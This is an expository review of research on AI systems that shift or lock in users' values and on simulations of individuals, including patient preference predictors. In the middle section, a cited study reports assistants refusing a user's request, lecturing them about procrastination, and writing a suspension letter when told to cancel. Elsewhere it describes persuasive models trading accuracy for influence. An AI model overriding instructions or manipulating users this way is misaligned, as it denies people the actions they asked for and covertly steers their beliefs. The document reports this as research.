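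Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Result for the original Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Bob's at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep a conspiracy theorist as he is |
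| Natural shifts | The Bob who would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Can still push people into lives they come to hate |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the system mustn't alter how his outlook develops | Leaves him alone | Rules out beneficial influence, such as teaching |
| Myopic | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
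| Privileged | One outlook the designer picks | Depends on the pick | The designer must decide which Bob is right |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob must do at least as well as with no system | Leaves him alone | May allow nothing but inaction |

Following a person's initial values doesn't guarantee that the person will keep them. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores every step at −10.

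ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable", is the most cautious of the eight. It allows influence that every version of the person welcomes, but the original Bob objects to even one conspiracy theory, so in his case the system can only do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* objects that a system following this test would often recommend inaction in practice, because inaction always passes.

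These examples are tiny, use invented scores, and assume that different Bobs' scores are comparable. If the original Bob had known how the scores were added up, he could have scored conspiracy theories at −1,000 to protect himself, and the converted Bob could then have raised his own scores.

But Carroll and colleagues make a point that doesn't depend on realistic numbers. They apply the same table to a system that acts as a personal trainer. Diana is tired and doesn't want it to nudge her into exercise, but after a workout she wants it to nudge her every time. Many people who would condemn converting Bob might approve of nudging Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, a formula can treat them differently only if it uses information about how each change came about, as well as the scores.

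### How far conversations with AI move people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured such influence in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original persuasive effect remained.

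Instructions and training that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Tailoring messages to the individual added little, though an earlier 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues had suggested a larger effect. According to Tomašev and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the people it was trying to persuade. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which knows someone's values and emotional weak points could tailor its manipulation to them. Neither experiment fully tests this risk, because the models had no record like Maya's, built up over months.

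Lasting persuasion can leave people better informed. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, which Tomašev and colleagues also describe, brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These studies measured opinions and factual beliefs, which may be easier to change than values. But they show that a change can pass the developer's tests for lasting change whether it came from accurate information or false claims.

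### What makes a change legitimate

Keswani and colleagues think a system should ideally follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences and might ignore other changes. Three signs that a change is legitimate come up repeatedly: the person was well informed, nobody manipulated them, and they endorse the change both before and after it happens.

*Constructive Alignment* includes a version of the first, which forbids a system from increasing the factual errors in beliefs that shape what someone wants. That rules out persuading people with false claims, but an assistant could still steer Maya by telling her only the true facts that favour one side. The opposite problem would arise if Maya had a child and came to favour parents. She might not be able to name any new fact she had learned, yet few people would call her new view illegitimate.

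Manipulation is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as pursuing a goal by influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest argument. It adds that researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasises covertly pursuing an aim that the person hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

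Suppose developers train an assistant on Maya's approval, and she approves more often once she stops worrying about parents. The training could favour replies that calm her worries, even if every reply is honest and no one at the company wants to change her mind. It is unclear whether a pattern nobody intended counts as a hidden aim, so a more useful test is whether the replies would still persuade her if she knew what the training had rewarded.

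Requiring a person to endorse a change afterwards won't protect Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he is glad he changed. *Constructive Alignment* judges endorsement from the person's final outlook, so Bob's change would pass that part of its test and would have to be ruled out by the other conditions. Requiring endorsement beforehand as well would protect him, but it would also rule out some of the best changes people make. For example, someone who grew up despising a neighbouring group, and lost the prejudice by making friends there, may have become a person his younger self would have been ashamed of.

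It may be more reasonable to ask a person to endorse the process that changes their values than the values that result. Before the sessions begin, Maya could say whether she is willing to let new facts, arguments with friends or an assistant's suggestions change her mind. The prejudiced man might have agreed that meeting people is a fair way to learn about them, without guessing how it would change his views. This doesn't resolve every case, since the young nobleman would have rejected any process that ended with him keeping the land.

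*Constructive Alignment* also proposes limits on how far a system may move someone from where they would have been without it. It suggests adding up the gap between the two at every step. But that penalises lasting changes, even good ones. If a good teacher shifted Maya's weight on children by 0.1 and the shift lasted fifty weeks, it would use as much of the limit as a shift of 1.0 that lasted five weeks. *Constructive Alignment* also acknowledges that the path without the system may itself be harmful, for example when someone is addicted.

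The remaining two conditions require the system to avoid creating lasting conflict among a person's wants, goals and values, and to keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. The condition about conflict could hinder moral change, which often begins with such a conflict. Maya changed her mind about parents only after noticing that her choices didn't fit her belief that everyone's life counts equally.

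### Holding people to their old answers

A developer who worries about influence may decide to trust only Maya's early answers. But a system that holds on to old values can influence people too. Tomašev and colleagues model a user whose values $V$ adjust to changing circumstances, while an assistant pulls them back towards $M$, its slowly updated picture of the user:

$$\dot V = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M)$$

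The dots mean rates of change. $E$ stands for the values that would suit the user's circumstances best, and $w$ is how quickly the user adapts to them. The strength of the assistant's pull is $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its picture. If $E$ moves steadily at speed $v$, the user ends up behind it by:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $v = 0.002$ and $w = 0.05$, the lag is 0.04 without an assistant. With an assistant, and with $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1, it doubles to 0.08. Raising the pull $\alpha$ to 0.5 increases the lag to 0.24, and raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 as well brings it back to 0.08. Users may not notice the problem, because the assistant still seems to understand them when both it and they are out of date.

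Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's pull on the user and speeding up its learning whenever the user falls behind the values that would suit them best. In their simulation of a sudden change, weakening the pull alone wasn't enough, because the assistant kept its old picture of the user and later drew them back toward it. They admit that very fast updating could make the system swing back and forth. A more serious problem is that the system has to measure how far behind someone is, which nobody knows how to do. Someone who resisted a bad social trend would look as if they had fallen behind. The results also come from equations and simulated users, so they show how lock-in could happen but not how common it is.

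Yang (2026, *When History Overrides Intent*) collected 118 public user reports about how assistants had used people's history or handled their current wishes. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant refused, listed the day's earlier "final" attempts and accused the user of procrastinating. Yang searched for reports of this kind, so the collection can't show how often such cases happen.

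Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people. When the assistant wrote a letter suspending something the user had told it to cancel, 75% of people sent the letter, though eleven of them still said they wanted to cancel. Open resistance was easier to spot and stopped some people from completing the task, but the letters that were sent carried out the users' instructions.

Users of AI companions describe the same problem in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026). One complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." Another said the AI treated them as introverted in every situation, although correcting it sometimes helped.

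Yang proposes checking whether the finished action does what the user asked, as well as whether the assistant completed a task. An assistant may use the user's history to interpret an instruction, but it needs the user's permission to override an instruction based on that history. Alice and the nobleman gave that permission in advance, but the people whose letters were rewritten didn't.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) focuses on what the assistant remembers. It tracked 1,554 cases of continuing interest in a subject and found that 77% strengthened over time, 13% faded and 8% were newly emerging. It recommends memory records that show which way an interest is moving, how recent the evidence is, any evidence against it and when to stop relying on the record. Interests are easier to follow than values, but the same kind of record could work for Maya. It could show that she gave parents priority until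 last year and has given them none since, along with her reason. It could also include an instruction to ask her again if she has a child.

Current systems may not use such a record well. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models on simulated users whose preferences about how an assistant should behave changed over time. None of the combinations adapted reliably.

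## What counts as a faithful model of a person

Suppose the developer of Maya's system has decided that it should follow her current values, and has marked which of her old answers are out of date. The developer still has to check whether the system represents her, and matching her answers is not enough to show that it does.

### Six standards, from weakest to strongest

The least demanding standard is that the system's answers match the person's. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 92.2% of 1,430 Swiss adults aged 58 and over would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they faced a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. A program that predicted refusal for everyone would be right 92% of the time without any information about individuals, but it would be wrong about everyone who answered differently from the majority.

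A better system distinguishes the person from others like them. The developer can test this by swapping Maya's record for that of another woman of the same age and education. If the system predicts Maya's answers equally well from either record, it isn't using anything particular to her. A system might pass this test by learning from her record that she leans towards patient A in pair 17, where most similar people choose B. But it may still report that she always chooses A, when she does so only 62% of the time.

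The system should be uncertain where the person wavers. A prediction of 50% could mean that Maya is torn, or that her record doesn't cover the question, and the system should indicate which. The developer can check whether Maya picks patient A about 60% of the time in the pairs where the system puts the chance at 60%. But if researchers decide at random which patient to call A, a system that gives 50% for every pair will also pass this check. A fitted choice model could give the right probability for every pair of kidney patients, but its eight weights can't predict whether Maya would want doctors to resuscitate her.

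To test whether a system can predict answers to new kinds of question, the developer should hold back a whole subject, because questions held back at random will mostly resemble others in the record. Even on a new subject, a system can predict an answer correctly without capturing the person's reasons for it. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of software for predicting patients' wishes, Marchegiani (2026) imagines a language model whose training data link ordering Chinese food and watching horror films with refusing life support. If Maya does both and would refuse life support, the model's prediction is correct, but her tastes in food and films aren't why she would refuse.

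A system that gives a person's reasons has to identify what actually led to her choices, and its predictions should depend on the same thing. If it reports that Maya favours parents because young children would grieve, changing the children's ages from five to forty should change both its prediction and her choice. It might also correctly report that she decides close pairs by who drinks, even though she has disowned that habit.

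The most demanding standard is that the person recognises the values in the model as their own. But Maya could approve of a well-written profile that predicts none of her choices, so her recognition is stronger evidence of a faithful model when the system also meets the other standards.

### Normalised accuracy and the share of the gap closed

An accuracy score can include partial credit for near misses instead of counting only exact matches. In *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), a simulation that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Under that rule, a program that always answers 4 scores at least 0.5, and it would average 0.71 if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale.

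Average error has a similar weakness, because a system can keep it low by making predictions near the middle. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures error separately for people with low, intermediate and high personality scores. It also compares each model's answers with those it gave without seeing the person's writing.

Normalised accuracy is meant to allow for the fact that people don't fully agree with themselves. Researchers divide the simulation's accuracy by the person's retest agreement, so a score of 100% means that the simulation matches the person's answers as often as the person does on a second attempt. With invented figures for a demographic baseline, a simulation and a person's retest agreement, the scores look like this:

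| | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic baseline | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation | 70% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Person's own retest agreement | 80% | 100% | 100% |

A normalised accuracy of 87.5% suggests that the simulation is nearly as good as the person. But a system given only age, sex, education and income already scores 75%, so most of the simulation's score doesn't depend on anything personal. The last column shows what the personal answers added:

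$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{simulation} - \text{baseline}}{\text{retest agreement} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{70-60}{80-60} = 50\%$$

This measure is unstable when the gap is small. If the baseline were 77%, a change of one percentage point in accuracy would move the share by 33 points. A stronger baseline also lowers the share without any change in the simulation. Researchers should therefore report all three accuracies alongside either ratio.

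### Why retest agreement isn't a ceiling

A model can exceed a person's consistency with themselves, which Kinzinger and Hartmann describe as a ceiling for simulations. If Maya picks A over B 62% of the time, she agrees with herself only 53% of the time, but a model that always predicts A is right 62% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by her self-consistency gives a normalised accuracy of 117% on that pair.

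The model does better because a retest compares one noisy answer with another, whereas the model's answer never varies. If she picks A with probability $p$, then:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 \;\le\; \max(p,\,1-p)$$

The left side is her retest agreement, and the right side is the accuracy of a model that always gives her usual answer. Her retest agreement is an average of $p$ and $1-p$, weighted by those same two numbers, so it can't exceed the larger of them. The two sides are equal only if she always picks the same patient or picks each patient half the time. The gap is largest when $p$ is 0.75, where she agrees with herself 62.5% of the time and the model is right 75% of the time.

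The highest accuracy a model can be expected to reach over a whole questionnaire depends on how her inconsistency is spread across the questions. A retest agreement of 80% could come from someone who is certain about 60% of the questions and tosses a coin on the rest, and then no model could be expected to beat 80%. It could also come from someone who gives her usual answer 89% of the time on every question, and a model that always gave that answer would be right 89% of the time. With a ceiling of 89%, the simulation in the table has closed only about 35% of the gap.

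These calculations assume that Maya's leaning stays the same between the two showings and that her first answer doesn't influence her second. The second assumption fails if she remembers her first answer. Suppose she repeats it from memory half the time and otherwise decides afresh. Her retest agreement on the 62% pair rises to 76%, but a model that always predicts A is still right 62% of the time. Its normalised accuracy falls from 117% to 81%, although neither the model nor Maya's leaning has changed.

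Retest agreement can therefore be lower or higher than the best score a model could get on a fresh question, depending on how much people remember of their first answers. A system could also score 76% on the retest by copying Maya's first answer from its record, so repeated questions are a fair test only if the developer removes the earlier answers.

### Copying a person's wavering or her usual choice

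If the system imitates Maya by picking A at random 62% of the time, as often as she does, it matches her answers only 53% of the time. Always picking A matches 62% of them, so a developer who scores models on single answers will favour one that always picks A.

Scoring probabilities avoids this. One common method squares the difference between the predicted probability of A and the outcome, which is 1 if she picks A and 0 if she picks B. Lower scores are better. If she picks A 62% of the time, a prediction of 62% scores 0.236 on average, a prediction of 50% scores 0.25, and certainty that she will pick A scores 0.38. The method penalises false certainty heavily, but the first two scores are so close that the developer needs many answers to distinguish a slight leaning from none.

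How the system should use the probability depends on its job. A survey researcher who simulates a hundred people like Maya needs about 62 of them to pick A, because if all hundred do, the survey will show a consensus that doesn't exist. If the system allocates kidneys for her, copying her wavering would include any variation caused by tiredness, which she would probably want removed. But she may waver because both patients have a strong claim. In that case, she would have given 38 kidneys out of a hundred to patients like B, and a system that always follows her usual choice would give them none.

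When the system has only one such decision to make, it can avoid the problem by telling Maya that the case is close and asking her. It can't do this when the person is unconscious.

### Speaking for patients who can't be asked

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman left in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She had written no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would want to stay on a feeding tube. In such cases, relatives often have to follow the standard of substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would if she could.

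Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model fine-tuned on material such as a patient's emails, health records and answers to questions about treatment. It would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she was about both. An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would have used only what people with similar demographic characteristics say they want.

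Relatives often guess wrong, which is part of the case for both proposals. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered hypothetical illnesses. The patients said which treatments they would want, and the surrogates, mostly relatives, predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, which summarises the review, their predictions were right 79% of the time for the patient's current state of health but only 58% for dementia.

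Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better, and neither did those who had discussed treatment with the patient. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such conversations only make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. Surrogates may err partly because people assume others share their views. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships about end-of-life decisions. The participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they would themselves.

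A rule that used no information about the individual did as well as the relatives. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, which were easier than those in the full review. Relatives can sometimes identify a patient's unusual wish, which the rule can't do, but the totals don't show how often they did.

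Surrogates may also seem less accurate than they are because patients change their own answers. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. If patients matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time, the surrogates' 68% accuracy would become a normalised accuracy of 85% (68/80).

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites Park and colleagues' simulations and suggests that something like 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the simulations' score was a share of people's agreement with their own earlier answers on a retest, and the surrogates' score was not. Marchegiani makes the same mistake by treating a score of 84% as the share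 of preferences that the simulations got right.

### The first test of a preference predictor

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, tested predictors on 1,811 Swiss adults who had said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, one on information likely to be in health records, and one on richer information about personal preferences. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

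In the Swiss survey of older adults, which drew on the same data source, 58.6% wanted resuscitation. If the two samples were similar, always predicting yes would have been correct about 59% of the time, and the best model did about twelve percentage points better. Even the demographic model beat the partners, so beating them doesn't show that a model has learned anything personal. The test also covered only one hypothetical question, so it can't show whether any of the models would work on other questions.

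None of these models was the fine-tuned language model that Earp and colleagues had proposed. In April 2026 they were still working on a detailed prototype.

### Objections to the predictor

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the patient's emails and records show what she wanted, her family and doctors can read them directly. They can also see when she wrote something and whether she was joking, information that fine-tuning doesn't preserve. If her records contain nothing relevant, the model will still answer, perhaps in a convincing imitation of her style, but based on patterns from other people. Marchegiani would instead have software find the patient's relevant statements and present them word for word, with their dates and sources, for her family and doctors to interpret.

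This is a good objection when a patient has said plainly what she wants, or has said nothing useful. Many records probably fall in between. A patient may have written about her faith, her fear of depending on others and her father's stroke without mentioning a feeding tube. Someone has to work out what those remarks imply, and Marchegiani would leave that to relatives, whose predictions are often wrong. A P4 might do better, but that needs testing.

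Some critics think that respecting patients means acting on their reasons, and that a machine can't appreciate those reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to appreciate them either. If a daughter correctly reports that her father would refuse treatment, doctors don't ignore her even if she never understood why. They add that a P4 could cite its evidence, such as an email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Relatives could check that the email exists and judge how much it matters. But they would also need to know whether the email affected the prediction, or whether the model found it afterwards to support an answer it would have given anyway.

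Patients may also care about how others reach a decision, and some would hate having a program read their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would make the P4 voluntary and let people choose which sources it uses. They cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues agree with a critic that the P4 should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even when the patient would have chosen something else. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles had stopped him from consenting to intravenous drugs. A system designed to predict his choice should predict that he would refuse the drugs, but one designed to represent his deeper values might recommend them.

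This makes the P4 harder to test. Earp and colleagues mainly recommend asking healthy people what they would want in hypothetical situations and comparing their answers with the predictions. If the man with the fear of needles says he would refuse the drugs, a P4 that recommends them will fail this test even if it represents his deeper values perfectly. The researchers would also have to ask him, while he can still answer, whether he wants others to respect his fear or overrule it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the P4's recommendation reflects his values or replaces them with more sensible ones.

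Other critics would rather help people state their wishes in advance, and Funer and Hempeler (2026) call for more investment in digital tools for this. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write advance directives. They welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct while still well. The person could then reject a wrong prediction, or a reason they don't accept, before anyone relied on it.

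In a similar study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to act as their proxy in planning future care. The study reports 86.7% agreement with the agent, but the group was small, and it is easier for people to agree with an agent they have just trained than to pick out their own profile from several altered ones. The participants could also object when the agent got them wrong, which an incapacitated patient can't do.

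## How closely current systems match a particular person

Two large studies have compared simulations with the people they imitate, and their results seem to conflict. Park and colleagues found that a language model given a long interview with a person and a set of that person's survey answers could predict their other survey answers almost as well as the person's own answers on a retest did. A team at Columbia University gave a model more than 500 answers from each person and found that the answers hardly improved its accuracy. Differences in the studies' questions, records of each person and scoring methods explain much of the conflict.

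### Simulations built from interviews

Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked them to tell their life stories, then asked about subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

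In the latest version of the paper, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each participant's answers to 150 of the survey questions. The prompt never includes the participant's answer to the question being predicted. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies in the first.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
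| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% | 0% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 47% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 65% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 95% | 77% |
| Person's own retest agreement | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A program that always gave the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time. The demographic facts added only about one percentage point, even though they included party and ideology. The interview added ten, which is good evidence that the model was using information about the individual.

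The 2024 version of the paper reported a normalised accuracy of 85% for simulations that an older model, GPT-4o, produced from the interviews. The same calculation with the current figures gives 87% for simulations based on the interview alone and 75% for always choosing the most common answer.

The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work, a sensible prediction that reveals nothing about the student's values. Accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random. It was 68.7% when they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, so the model relied mostly on what people said rather than how they said it.

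Neither the interviews nor the survey answers helped to predict what participants did in five games involving money, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 using demographic facts, 0.29 using the interview and survey answers, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants weren't very consistent either, as their own choices differed by 0.21 between two attempts, but more accurate predictions were still possible.

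Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If Maya tells the interviewer that generosity matters to her, a simulation may repeat this accurately and still incorrectly predict how much she gives away. Her interview wouldn't show whether she had failed to live up to the value or overstated it.

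The simulations were also too consistent, like Jenke and King's synthetic respondents. When the researchers ran the combined simulations of 200 participants twice, the two runs gave the same survey answer 95% of the time, while the participants themselves repeated their answers 80% of the time.

Three of the paper's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They collected the data and ran the first analyses before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

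### The same people in 19 new studies

The Columbia study grew out of Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, mostly about personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. Simulations built from these answers were 72% accurate on held-out questions, or 88% after normalisation. Toubia and colleagues didn't report how accurate simulations would be with demographic facts alone.

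Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). The studies measured 164 outcomes, including how likely people were to share an article or apply for a job. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and asked it to answer the new questions as that person would. They gave partial credit for answers close to the person's own.

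| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person. The improvement over demographic facts was 0.002, which could be due to chance. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others to a question also had simulations that gave higher answers. It rose more clearly, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The correlation was above zero even without personal information because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

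Peng and colleagues use a simple example to show how the correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation based only on their demographics predicts a 3 for both. One based on their full records predicts 3 and 5, which ranks them correctly but is still one point off for each person. That could help a company decide which of the two to approach first. But if Maya is one of them and wants a system to speak for her, its prediction of her answer is no more accurate than before.

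The Columbia accuracy of 74.8% is slightly higher than the 72% that Toubia and colleagues reported. The new study looks much less favourable mainly because it also compares these simulations with ones that had less information. Toubia and colleagues' two figures imply that people agreed with their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. If people had been equally consistent on the new questions, the simulations with full records would have had a normalised accuracy of about 91%. A model with no personal information would have scored about 90%, and random answers 77%.

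### What is particular to one person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much models can predict about a person beyond the average answer to each question. They split each answer into four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{average answer} + \text{general tendency} + \text{question-specific difference} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose people on average give a health policy 40 points out of 100, and Maya gives it 70. If she would average 60 when asked many times, 10 of the 30 points between her and the average person are noise. If she also rates everything about 2 points higher than other people do, the remaining 18 points are specific to this question. Her values would mostly show up in those 18 points. If she cares a lot about equality, she should differ from other people on questions about equality, but not on questions about jazz.

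Twin-2K-500 includes some questions that people answered twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used these repeated answers to estimate how much of the variation in people's differences from the average answer was noise (39%), general tendency (6%) and question-specific (55%). The question-specific differences therefore lasted at least a few weeks, though some people may have remembered their first answers. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of these lasting differences, while a language model given the rest of the person's record recovered about 10%.

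Ahn and colleagues also scored a rule that predicts the average answer for everyone. It was more accurate than the language models in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales from 0 to 100. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because it needs other people's answers to the same question, which a developer who works only with Maya won't have. The models' predictions did reflect some individual differences. In the Columbia data, they explained 4.4% of how people differed from the average, but almost none of it when the researchers swapped predictions between people.

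Many studies of simulations wouldn't have revealed this problem. Ahn and colleagues found 52 papers that used language models' predictions of human answers. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six reported how well the average answer would have predicted them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to state the level at which they tested a simulation, because it can pass at one level and fail at another. When Di Cursi and colleagues tested predictions of personality scores, many models' predictions stayed close to what the models would have predicted for anyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only in some cases.

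### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five ways in which their simulations misrepresented people, and Park and colleagues later checked for the same problems in theirs.

The simulations were too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those of a model given no personal information (an average gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they imitated (0.252). Peng and colleagues call this insufficient individuation. Part of it is unavoidable, because no simulation can predict the noise in people's answers. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations given both interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic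 simulation 75% of the time.

When the Columbia simulations departed from the generic answer, they often moved towards a demographic stereotype. Their answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of simulations that had only demographic facts, even though they also had hundreds of the person's other answers. Park and colleagues' combined simulations relied less on stereotypes. When they departed from the answer that demographic facts suggested, they matched the person 64% of the time.

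The Columbia simulations were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, a pattern Peng and colleagues call representation bias. They suggest that the model's training data may represent these groups better. Park and colleagues found that the groups their simulations predicted worst were also the ones whose own answers changed most over two weeks, which may partly explain the differences in accuracy. The Columbia study asked each question only once, so its data can't show whether the simulations were less accurate for a group because the model represented it poorly or because its members answered less consistently.

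The fourth distortion is ideological bias. Compared with the answers of the people they imitated, the Columbia simulations' answers expressed more belief that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They also showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithms and less concern that online targeting intrudes on privacy. The simulations did worse on questions where one answer would make a person look good, and seemed to choose that answer more often than people did. I think this is the most worrying of the five distortions for a system that represents someone's values, because it could make Maya seem kinder and more trusting than she is, and she might be reluctant to correct a flattering picture.

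A long interview may reduce this bias or reverse it. Park and colleagues combined answers to questions about whether people are trustworthy, fair and helpful into an index from −1 to 1. Participants scored −0.16. Simulations built from survey answers scored 0.12, and those built from both survey answers and interviews scored −0.05. Simulations built from interviews alone scored −0.24, slightly less trusting than the participants.

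Finally, the Columbia simulations were too knowledgeable and too rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly when people didn't. In a new experiment, they also failed to reproduce people's tendency to stick with a default option. They showed that tendency strongly in a famous experiment, probably because descriptions of it were in their training data. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites related work by Kumar and colleagues, which found that models can't imitate people who perform worse than the models do. A simulation of Maya might therefore leave out the choices she made because she misread a number. She may be glad to lose those, but the simulation could also leave out her rule about ignoring small differences in life-years, and she might want to keep that rule.

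### Why the results differ

Both teams also trained conventional prediction programs based on decision trees. Unlike the language models, these programs learned from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting, so their results give a rough idea of how much useful information each person's record contained. In Park and colleagues' study, such a program was 62.1% accurate when given demographic facts and 72.6% when also given the person's other survey answers. In the Columbia study, the correlation stayed below 0.29 even when the program had the full record and 650 other people's answers to learn from. The Columbia records seem to have contained much less information about the answers the researchers wanted to predict.

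That makes sense because the General Social Survey often asks several questions on one subject, such as whether abortion should be legal in different circumstances, so a person's answers to some of them help to predict the others. The Columbia records consisted mainly of personality tests, reasoning tests and choices about money, while the new studies asked about things like privacy, luxury goods and the news. HugAgent found a similar limit when it gave models an interview on one topic and asked them about another.

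Peng and colleagues also questioned the 2024 results because they couldn't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions, and because models might already have learned about well-known surveys. The current version of Park and colleagues' paper leaves out 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Learning typical answers can't explain the rest of the gain, since simulations given only demographic facts did little better than always choosing the most common answer. But the model may also have learned from published research which answers tend to go together, which would help it more on a famous survey than on a new one.

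A language model may use a person's record poorly even when the record is relevant. In Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues found that the language model recovered about a quarter of the lasting question-specific differences between people on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions about other things. They couldn't tell whether the records lacked relevant information or the model failed to use it. A simple statistical model explained 15% of how people differed from the average, compared with the language model's 5%. The statistical model had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the language model missed information in the records.

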